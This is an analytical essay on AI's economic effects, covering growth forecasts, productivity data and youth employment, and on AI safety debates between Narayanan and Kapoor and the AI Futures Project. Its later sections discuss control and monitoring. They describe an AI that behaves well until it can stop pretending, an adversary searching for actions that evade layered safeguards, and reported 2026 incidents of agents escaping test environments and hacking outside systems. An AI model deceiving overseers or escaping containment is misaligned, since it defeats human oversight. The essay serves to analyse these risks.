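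Changing two of Acemoglu's assumptions is enough to move his forecast from the top of the table to the middle. If 40 per cent of GDP is exposed to AI and firms can profitably automate 80 per cent of that, his unchanged figure for cost savings gives a gain of 4.6 per cent over ten years, or nearly half a percentage point a year.

The forecasters also disagree about how the mix of industries will change. Arnon expects industries that use a lot of AI, such as software and professional services, to make up a growing share of the economy, which raises the total gain slightly. The OECD team emphasises the opposite effect, known as Baumol's cost disease. As AI makes some services cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on things it has hardly improved, such as nursing care, and this shift lowers the total gain. This effect was strong in the past, when farming and manufacturing shrank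 as a share of spending partly because they had become so efficient.

AI could be a major technology and still add little to growth each year. If over 50 years it takes over work that now accounts for 40 per cent of all costs, and does it for a quarter of the price, the simple formula gives a 30 per cent rise in TFP, or about half a percentage point a year. That is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect than Arnon's forecast of 3.7 per cent by 2075, which is hard to reconcile with their view that AI may eventually do most cognitive tasks. Their slow-diffusion scenario therefore implies more growth than the most cautious economists forecast, spread over a long time.

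### What economists expected in 2026

Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median forecast of 2.5 per cent annual growth for the American economy in both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Eight of nine official and private forecasts for the first period were lower, between 1.9 and 2.1 per cent. The exception was the White House budget office, at 2.8 per cent. The economists expected total factor productivity growth to rise from about 1 per cent a year to 1.2 per cent by 2030 and 1.5 per cent by 2050. The computer boom of the late 1990s added perhaps 0.65 percentage points to productivity growth. If AI accounts for the whole increase the economists expected, it would have about a third of that effect by 2030 and most of it by 2050.

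Respondents also made forecasts assuming rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Even under this assumption, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, slightly below the American average between 1951 and 1973. AI experts expected 5.3 per cent. The economists were much less certain in this scenario, with a typical range from 1 to 7 per cent.

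These answers suggest that better evidence about AI's abilities would not end the argument over growth. When the researchers separated the sources of disagreement, they found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. The economists' caution gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, but it rests mostly on historical cases that Narayanan and Kapoor also use, such as electricity.

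A Yale team used the survey's forecasts to build a scenario in which productivity grows by 2.5 per cent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 per cent over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). That would be a clear improvement, but productivity has grown that fast before.

### Productivity as measured

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but by only 2.4 per cent over the year to that quarter. The gap is a reason to distrust any single quarter, because two of the preceding three must have averaged only about 1.3 per cent.

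Productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 per cent since 1947. Growth has improved since the 2010s, but the measured period starts three years before ChatGPT's release and includes the pandemic. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1 per cent in the latest year, so that year's gains came from elsewhere in the economy. This would fit a technology used mostly in offices, but also other explanations.

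National statistics can't detect an effect as small as the one Acemoglu predicts. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gave the first estimate of the same year's growth. The December revision added 0.3 percentage points, more than four times the annual effect he predicts from AI. Earlier in the year, the Bureau had raised its estimate of growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year, largely because people had worked fewer hours than it first thought, while its estimate of output had not changed.

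Larger effects should be visible in productivity data. If AI added 1.5 percentage points to the 1.5 per cent annual growth of the last business cycle, productivity would grow by about 3 per cent a year, and several years at that rate would be hard to attribute to data revisions. A few years without such growth would be weaker evidence against the high forecasts, because firms that are still reorganising can look less productive than they are.

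### Spending on data centres is not yet productivity

AI already has a large effect on GDP through the money companies spend on building it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent. The first estimate of GDP growth for the quarter was 3.4 per cent. The government later raised it to 4.3 per cent, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026).

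Much of this spending buys foreign goods, which GDP excludes. If a company builds a data centre with $6 billion of imported chips and servers and $4 billion of American construction and equipment, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $4 billion. That increase comes in the year of construction, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for the data centre. Any gain in productivity comes later, when other firms use the computing power to produce more with the same resources.

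The economist Menzie Chinn calculates in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) that imports of AI-related hardware have subtracted about as much from recent US GDP growth as spending on computers and software has added. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which also adds to American output.

The building boom also takes resources from other industries. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) notes that some businesses can't find construction workers and that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent after years of decline. Construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Baker, an economist who regards the boom as a bubble, also attributes much of the growth in consumer spending to rising share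 prices. The present boom doesn't prove that AI is useful, and if Baker is right, a stock-market fall could sharply reduce GDP growth without making AI any less useful.

### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's estimate covers only savings on tasks that people already do. An economist who used Hulten's theorem this way in 1890 to forecast the effects of electricity would have added up the savings from replacing gas lamps and steam engines, but missed the refrigerator, the radio and the assembly line. Arnon lists three effects missing from the Penn Wharton model: changes in product quality, new products and kinds of work, and any effect on innovation. Some of these effects could be negative. If a company replaced good customer service with cheap, bad service, for example, the model would count only the saving.

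AI's effect on research could outweigh everything else in the calculation. If AI helped scientists and engineers enough to raise underlying annual TFP growth from 1 to 1.2 per cent, TFP after ten years would be about 2 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, three times Acemoglu's total. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his paper claims to assess AI's effect on the whole economy but sets aside the most important channels in a single sentence. This is a fair criticism of the headline number. Acemoglu would reply that such benefits rarely arrive within ten years, as was the case with electricity.

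The list of exposed tasks is also out of date, because researchers based it on their judgment of what systems of GPT-4's generation could do, or might soon do with extra software. Each improvement in models can expose more tasks. Arnon allows for some growth in the share of GDP affected, from just under 10 per cent to around 15 per cent over two decades, partly because more automation becomes profitable.

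Narayanan gives a reason to doubt that even very wide use of AI will raise productivity much. In his World Bank slides, he compares generative AI to the internet, which now plays a part in most knowledge work. He writes that this would have sounded crazy when the internet was new, yet the internet's effects on productivity have been small. The comparison is a useful warning against assuming that wide use means higher output, but it is less helpful if AI starts to do the work itself, which the internet never did.

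### A model in which growth explodes

Today, a country that doubles its machinery without adding workers gets much less than double the output, because it runs short of people to operate the machines. If AI and robots could do every job, the shortage would disappear. Doubling the machines would also double the workforce, and output would double too. The economy's growth rate would then be

*i* × *a* − *d*

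where *i* is the share of output that the country invests, *a* is the annual output from each unit of capital, and *d* is the share of capital that wears out each year. Suppose it invests 25 per cent of its output and 10 per cent of its capital wears out annually.

| Annual output per unit of capital | Growth rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 40% |

In an economy that needs human workers, doubling the efficiency of production speeds up growth temporarily, but growth slows as machines outnumber the people available to run them. If AI can do the workers' jobs, growth stays at the higher rate. If AI also does the research that raises efficiency, a larger economy can pay for more AI systems to do it, and growth keeps accelerating until energy, materials or something else runs short.

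Epoch AI built a much more detailed version of this loop in *GATE* (2025), a simulation that lets users change the assumptions. Investment in AI buys more computing power and better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. This raises output, some of which investors can put into more AI. Some features of the model slow this growth. Investors face extra costs if they expand too quickly, and the model's underlying growth theory assumes that new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

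*GATE* differs from the modest forecasts mainly in how much work AI can take over. Acemoglu fixes the amount in advance, at 4.6 per cent of GDP. In *GATE* the amount depends on computing power and can keep rising towards all tasks. Growth explodes only if AI comes close enough to doing all tasks that the work left to people no longer holds back the rest. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose review the Forecasting Research Institute summarises, put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about even, provided that developers build AI able to replace human labour broadly. They listed regulation and physical limits among the things that might prevent it.

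The survey's rapid scenario does not quite meet that condition, because in it AI surpasses people at most tasks but not all. An economist could therefore accept the mathematics of *GATE* and still forecast growth of 3.5 per cent. A calculation based on the assumption that AI will take over 5 to 15 per cent of the economy's work is also not evidence against a future in which AI takes over nearly all of that work.

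## What has happened to employment

Employment records give some idea of how much work AI has taken over so far. Up to late 2026, studies from North America and Europe found little or no effect on the total number of jobs, but several found young people falling behind in the occupations where AI can do the most. Economists still dispute how much of this is due to AI.

### What each view predicts

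If AI spreads gradually, it should reduce hiring before it causes layoffs. Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people and 100 of them leave each year for other jobs or retirement. If AI lets the firm do the same work with 3 per cent fewer staff, it can hire 70 replacements instead of 100. Nobody loses a job, but newcomers find 30 per cent fewer openings. Laying off 30 people would save the same salaries, but the firm would have to pay redundancy and morale would suffer.

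If AI replaced workers rapidly, a hiring freeze would not reduce staff fast enough. If AI took over 30 per cent of the work at a firm of 1,000 people within a year, and the 100 people who left that year were not replaced, the firm would still have to dismiss 200 more to get the full saving. Many of those 200 would be experienced. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise American unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent.

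| | Gradual change | Rapid replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Total employment | Stays near its usual trend | Falls, starting with office work |
| Mix of occupations | Shifts slowly | Shifts much faster than in earlier decades |
| Hiring | Weakens first, mainly for beginners | Collapses in exposed occupations |
| Experienced staff | Mostly keep their jobs | Lose jobs soon after beginners do |
| Pay in exposed jobs | Changes little | Falls as applicants outnumber openings |

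*AI 2027* predicts that in late 2026 AI will be taking some jobs and creating others, and that the market for junior programmers will be in turmoil. It does not predict rapid replacement of workers this early, so stable employment in 2026 is evidence mainly against people who expected mass unemployment by now.

### Three studies from 2025

In October 2025, researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale University looked for upheaval in the range of jobs that Americans do. They used a dissimilarity index, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*. The standard formula for such an index is

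*D* = ½ × (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + …)

where *a* and *b* are an occupation's share of all workers at two dates. If 2 per cent of all workers moved from call centres to nursing homes and nothing else changed, the index would be 2 per cent.

Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* used the government's monthly household survey to compare changes in the mix of jobs during the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with changes in earlier periods, such as the arrival of the internet. The mix was changing slightly faster than before, but the acceleration had begun before generative AI came into wide use. The researchers wrote that large-scale automation by AI should have reduced the number of people working in the occupations at greatest risk, but they found no such decline.

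The blogger Friedman objects that these measures can't detect how AI changes the work within a job. That is true, but a gradualist would expect work to change while the jobs remain. A more serious weakness for this question is that the index combines workers of all ages.

Danish government records link individual workers to their employers, earnings and hours. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026; results first published in 2025) combined monthly records up to December 2024 with surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including marketing, IT support and teaching. They used a difference-in-differences method, comparing changes in pay and hours for people who took up chatbots with changes for people who didn't. They made similar comparisons between workplaces whose employers had different policies on AI.

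The study found no effect on earnings or hours, and its estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release. The same was true for heavy users, workers who reported large benefits and early-career jobs, according to a summary of the study under its earlier title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Workers had taken on new tasks, and some chatbot users had changed occupation, but there was no net change in hours or pay. This is the strongest evidence for gradual change in the first two years, but the data end before companies began selling capable coding agents.

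The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, was less reassuring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records for millions of Americans from the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into five equal groups by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with. They also adjusted for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as a fall in sales. By July 2025, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed. A November update put the decline at 16 per cent. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no such fall.

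### A wider gap among young Americans

In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the records to June of that year and adopted a simpler headline measure. Since November 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had fallen by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). On the same measure the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in a year. Comparing the new figure with the original 13 per cent would overstate the increase as six points, because the original used a different measure.

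Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen changed the measure because, after they improved how they matched job titles to occupations, the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring varied more with the choice of method, though they still pointed in the same direction. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they acknowledge that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

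The 19 per cent gap is the difference between the exposed and comparison groups, not the share of young people's jobs that have gone. If a graduate takes a warehouse job instead of a customer service job, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the comparison group, so the gap grows even though the graduate is working. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds at the firms in the sample fell by only about 2 per cent. That is still a poor result, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 per cent for people aged 35 to 40.

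The gap is also compatible with the stability that the Yale team found. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19 per cent shortfall among these exposed young workers amounts to about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample. Even if every missing worker had moved to a different occupation, the Yale index would have risen by only about one percentage point.

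Employers produced the gap by hiring fewer people and changed base pay little, as the gradual view predicts. Departures of young workers fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed.

Whether the pattern holds nationally is less certain. The ADP sample includes few small firms and too many people in exposed occupations. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by only 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, which could be due to chance. In the ADP records, it grew by 13 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ mainly in education, health care and public administration, where the Census survey shows young people in the most exposed jobs doing much better than those in the least exposed. Changes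 in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference, but exposed young workers may also be finding jobs with employers missing from ADP's sample, including new companies.

### France, Canada and Sweden

French researchers found a similar weakness in hiring. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France post from October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined permanent contracts, the most secure kind of job in France. The table shows their figures, as reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, alongside the American and Canadian ones.

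| Young workers | Period | More exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, employment, ages 22–25 | November 2022 to June 2026 | −11% | +10% |
| France, permanent hires, ages 21–29 | November 2022 to March 2026 | −28% | −7.5% |
| France, permanent contracts ending, ages 21–29 | November 2022 to March 2026 | −23% | −6% |
| Canada, hiring rate, ages 15–29 | Six months before November 2022 to six months before August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% |

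The French declines in hiring and departures largely cancel out. Suppose a firm of 1,000 hired 100 young people a year and lost 100. If both numbers changed by the French percentages for exposed jobs, it would hire 72 and lose 77. Its workforce would shrink by only five people a year, despite 28 fewer hires. This helps explain why firms that report intensive AI use do not differ significantly from others in total employment. The decline in departures also makes it harder to identify why hiring fell. Firms may be hiring less because AI does some of the work, or because fewer employees are leaving, which creates fewer vacancies. Employees may be staying because there are fewer jobs to move to.

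In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in the jobs least exposed to AI, the opposite of what one would expect if AI were the main cause. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada economists examined labour force surveys from 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, said that AI was no doubt changing how people work but might not yet be eliminating whole jobs. He also said that American tariffs, changes in immigration and rapid population growth make AI's effect hard to isolate.

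Economists at the Bank of Canada found a less comforting result when they followed people looking for work. Between 2015 and 2019, the job-finding rate in the most exposed occupations was 2.2 percentage points lower than in the least exposed, and by 2025 the gap had grown to 13.9 points, according to The Logic, a business news site. There was almost no difference in how often people lost or left their jobs. Both Canadian findings can be right, because each applicant's chances get worse if more people compete for the same number of openings. The Bank of Canada's comparison starts before the pandemic, so some of the change may predate ChatGPT.

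The Swedish study *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (Örebro University, 2026) attributes the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy. But it also finds that in AI-related fields, young people are having a harder time getting jobs while employment of older workers is rising. Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues (2026) compared US and EU workforce data and found that early-career employment shrank in both after 2022, with larger relative declines in jobs more exposed to AI.

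### Interest rates, overhiring and remote work

Google economists responded to the first "Canaries" paper by blaming interest rates (Fortune, 2026). American rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages firms from expanding. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the ones AI affects least. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for this sensitivity, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers stayed at 18 percentage points. (This gap compares only the top and bottom fifths of occupations, so it differs slightly from the headline figure.) Their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss part of the effect on office work. The timing is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the gap kept growing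 after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

If employers were only reversing pandemic overhiring, young people's employment in exposed jobs should have returned to its earlier position relative to other jobs and stayed there. In the ADP records, it gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed jobs up to mid-2020, returned to its starting point by November 2022, and has since fallen about 17 points below it. Overhiring is a more convincing explanation for particular occupations. In Canada, the hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding rose above 5 per cent around 2020 and 2021, fell to 2.5 per cent before ChatGPT's release, and has since slipped to 1.9 per cent.

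Remote work is harder to rule out because many of the jobs people can do from home are also jobs AI can help with. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports an argument from recent research that firms whose staff work at home have less reason to hire beginners, because beginners learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues. Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, the economist Peter John Lambert and a colleague found that the link between AI and weak junior hiring became much smaller once they allowed for remote work. In the ADP records, the same adjustment reduces the gap only from 18 to 15 points. Young people have also lost ground in AI-exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

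The result weakens most after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, which halves the gap to 9 points and leaves it only marginally significant. Graduates who studied during the pandemic may have learned less, or demand for graduates may have fallen for some other reason unrelated to AI. But AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's own effect. It is unclear from these records which interpretation is right.

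The best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 per cent less in occupations one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing tasks over. The effect shrank steadily with age, and working alongside AI had no comparable effect on the young. Interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce that pattern. AI probably caused some of the gap, but possibly well under half of it.

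### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to the December Fortune article "Goldman crunches the layoff math". That is about 5,000 a month. Employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, so AI would account for about 0.3 per cent of the total even if every attribution were correct. Goldman also estimates that construction work connected with data centres rose to 319,000 jobs above its trend over the same period, though many of those jobs will end when construction finishes.

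Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in job cuts. Investors may react better to news that AI has made a firm more efficient than to news that the firm hired too many people or has weak sales. Block and Snap both cited AI as a reason for cuts that had other plausible causes.

Employers have less to gain from blaming AI for job cuts on New York's official layoff notices than in statements to investors. By late May 2026, they had blamed automation for only about 0.2 per cent of the job losses reported on those notices. Firms may understate AI's role to avoid bad publicity, and a manager who cuts staff because of falling sales and expects AI to cover the remaining work could honestly leave the automation box blank. The notices also cover only mass layoffs at larger employers.

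Even a perfect count of layoffs would miss the people whom firms never hired. In the French occupations most exposed to AI, employers now sign about 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year with people in their twenties. That is more than the about 60,000 layoffs a year in Goldman's count for the whole United States, which has roughly five times as many workers. AI surely did not cause the whole French decline, but the comparison shows how much a layoff count could leave out.

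### What would distinguish the two predictions

American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, while payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America's "November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs". The low rate is consistent with gradual change and well below Amodei's 10 to 20 per cent, though the period he gave runs until 2030. The unemployment rate is also slow to reflect weak hiring. It can stay low while newcomers struggle to find work if few people lose their jobs, and it excludes graduates who give up looking and return to university.

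A gap that affects only beginners fits both predictions, since rapid replacement could also start with the easiest jobs to automate. Dismissals of experienced staff would be more informative, but in the ADP records these have not risen in exposed occupations. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of unemployment insurance claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. If similar evidence appeared nationwide, hiring would no longer be the main way firms adjust.

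The age of the affected workers will also help if researchers follow the same people over time. Someone who failed to get a first job at 24 in 2024 will be 27 in 2027, so the gap should reach workers about one year older each year even if AI has no further effect. There may already be a smaller gap among workers aged 26 to 30, although it is statistically significant in only one of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' two samples. A gap that opened among 40-year-olds within a year or two could not come from ageing and would support rapid replacement.

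A third test is whether firms that use AI heavily cut staff while producing as much as before, as rapid replacement would require. French firms have not done so yet, but Genre and Parpais found in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms that they expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Researchers would need to compare heavy and light users of AI in the same industry, because a recession could raise unemployment without any leap in AI. Firms often postpone reorganisation until a downturn forces them to cut costs, so several years of gradual change could still end in sudden layoffs.

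## Human work as supervision, and how risks are handled

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working time directing and checking AI systems, even when those systems are far more advanced than today's. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish capability (what a system can do) from power (how much it can change in the world). They accept that capability will probably keep rising indefinitely. But a system's power depends largely on what people connect it to and allow it to do, so people can limit it.

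### From doing the work to directing it

Narayanan and Kapoor cite factory work as a precedent for the shift to supervision. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs were manual labour. Factory workers now monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality, deal with breakdowns and do a few tasks that machines can't yet do. Trucking may change in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Karen Levy, who has studied truck drivers, on how much of the job isn't driving. Drivers inspect the vehicle twice a day, keep the cargo cold or strapped down, make repairs, and handle customers and paperwork. Levy expects most of these tasks to be automated long after highway driving is.

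Specifying the work also takes effort. When a company hires an outside firm to write software, it takes a long time to spell out exactly what the program should do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to work at the boundaries between AI systems, instructing one and checking its output before it goes to the next. Firms will be tempted to remove these handovers and let AI do the whole job. People would then have fewer chances to see what was happening, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the added risk will deter firms. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will be about specification and AI control.

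In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan says he expects human effort to move from building things to evaluating them, because AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify. He compares this to the change from rowing boats to powered ships. Rowers steered as they rowed, but a modern ship may have dozens of specialised roles for deciding where to go and how to get there.

Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes a bolder version from an interview that Narayanan gave the same month. Narayanan says AI will do every task that someone can specify precisely enough to recognise as a task. People will keep the "interstitial tasks" between those tasks, which can include working out what to do next. He thinks people are very unlikely to leave these to AI because of "unknown unknowns". But people also struggle with unforeseen situations, so his argument works only if they remain better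 than AI at improvising, or if society insists on having a person to hold responsible.

### A working day around 2040

A home insurance company might have a team of five supervising AI agents that settle 2,000 claims a day. If people had to approve every claim, at five minutes each, the company would need 21 of them. Narayanan and Kapoor think such approval usually either becomes rubber-stamping or loses the company business to a less careful rival. The company would therefore use other methods they recommend.

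At half past eight the supervisor reads the overnight alerts. Payouts for burst pipes have jumped by a fifth, and an automatic circuit breaker has paused them. The cause is a cold snap, so she restarts the payments. She spends the rest of the morning on claims involving a new kind of heat pump that has been flooding kitchens. The agents have been treating these claims sometimes as plumbing and sometimes as appliance claims, so she writes a rule and tests it on old claims.

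After lunch she audits 30 settled claims, her share of a random sample of 150. Then she takes a case the agents passed to her. A wall shared by two houses has collapsed, the owners have different insurers, and one owner has stopped answering letters. No procedure covers this, so she drives out to look at the wall and knocks on the neighbour's door. Before going home she refuses the sales department's request to let agents pay out up to $20,000 without approval. The limit stays at $5,000, and payments take a day to clear so the team can cancel a wrong one.

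If 2 per cent of settlements are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong settlement. If only one of the day's 2,000 is wrong, the chance is 7.5 per cent. An error that recurred once a day would still probably be found within six working weeks. The audit would probably miss an error that happened only once, so the company relies on the payment limit to keep the damage small.

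The same job could be much worse. *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Narayanan worries about "janitorial work", in which AI does much of the thinking and people take the blame for its failures. He also uses the established term "moral crumple zone" for someone nominally in charge of an automated system who cannot really see into it or control it. The imagined supervisor avoids this position because she can investigate an alert and refuse a higher limit.

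Narayanan considers the bad version avoidable, but he no longer seems to expect the market to prevent it on its own. In 2025 he and Kapoor predicted that market forces would be the main reason for the shift to supervision, since poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that too much AI research aims to replace workers and too little aims to make them more capable, and it attributes this partly to economic incentives.

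### Safety without solving alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor would also use the supervisor's methods against catastrophes. They support alignment research but don't want safety to depend on it, and they use phishing to explain why. A model asked for a persuasive email can't determine whether it will be used for fraud or advertising, and if its developer made it refuse such requests, honest users would lose out too. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training are better defences because they work whoever wrote the message. They argue that strengthening such defences would also help against an AI system that pursued harmful aims of its own.

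Organisations that use AI can add further protection by auditing a system before deployment and at intervals afterwards, monitoring it for unusual behaviour, and giving it access only to the data and tools its task requires. This last measure, which security engineers call "least privilege", limits the harm a system can do even if its aims differ from its owner's.

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give a system that much power until it had done well in less important work. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and tried to steal them, its owner would switch it off. A more sophisticated system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an important engineering problem, and note that developers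 can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help detect it.

Competition could tempt companies to skip these precautions. Steamboat operators, mines and meatpackers cut corners on safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that this kind of competition ends when regulation makes companies bear the cost of accidents. They add that safety and commercial success have gone together in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo outlasted Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. That is a small sample, and they offer social media as a counterexample, since companies there have faced less pressure because it is hard to trace a social harm to a particular product.

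Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious gap, because armed forces depend on models from civilian companies. A government that fears losing a military race may hesitate to restrain those companies.

### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to what they call nonproliferation, which relies on export controls, licences or bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). They sort resilience measures into four groups.

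| Aim | Examples | If AI became superintelligent |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen society | A free press, fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Build the capacity to respond | Research on risks, technical experts in government | Still useful |
| Prepare specific defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still useful |
| Spread AI and its oversight widely | Open models, access for defenders, several regulators | Could make AI harder to control |

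"AI as Normal Technology" also recommends the last group, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course. It argues that restriction would fail because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would need to become increasingly harsh. It adds that restriction would leave many products dependent on a few models with the same weaknesses, much as computer worms could spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

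The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI widely makes a crisis easier to manage. A government trying to cut off terrorists' money, for example, would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The group prefers rules for the leading companies and treaties between countries, which it thinks would reduce both the concentration of power and the danger from misaligned AI. It says it doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone.

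Each side's example fits a different kind of shock. A variety of models limits the harm from a flaw in any one of them, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous capability once thousands of people have it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restricting AI's ability to find security flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that more capable agents might plausibly upset that balance and that this possibility called for urgent action. They still look for ways to help defenders, but their case against restrictions is now weaker in cybersecurity.

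### Would the safeguards hold against a stronger AI?

The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is close to human level. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to find something better. But it expects such measures to fail against much more capable systems. To explain why, it borrows the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will probably protect you unless your adversary is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, in which case nothing will. Besides securing their computers, governments that face such adversaries try to make sure their own agents are loyal, which the group compares to AI alignment.

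If three independent safeguards each miss 5 per cent of dangerous actions, all three will miss only one in 8,000. This calculation is reasonable for accidents, but a capable adversary could search for an action that gets past all three. It might also need to succeed only once, and random audits are unlikely to catch a single event. Limiting permissions works better against such an adversary, because a system can't misuse access it doesn't have, unless it finds a way to obtain more.

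Narayanan and Kapoor's case for relying on control depends on their belief that AI will not become much more capable than people who are themselves using AI. Defenders can keep up if that belief is correct, but Narayanan and Kapoor give no other argument for relying on control if it is wrong.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents got out of their test environments and hacked outside systems. Kapoor and Narayanan see these incidents mainly as a security failure, though they admit they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Many AI safety researchers see them as an alignment failure and expect worse incidents as agents become more capable and learn to hide their reasoning.

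### Speculative risks and distant dangers

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until later measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because we cannot establish by observation now whether it will happen. They also reject numerical estimates of AI risk as a basis for policy. An insurer can use records of past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither records nor a precise model.

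The AI Futures Project replies that the risk of nuclear war is also hard to estimate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. Narayanan and Kapoor also treat the erosion of social trust by AI as a serious risk, although there is no precise model of how it might happen. These are good objections to drawing a sharp line between the two kinds of risk, though the group concedes that the chance of an AI catastrophe is harder to estimate than that of nuclear war.

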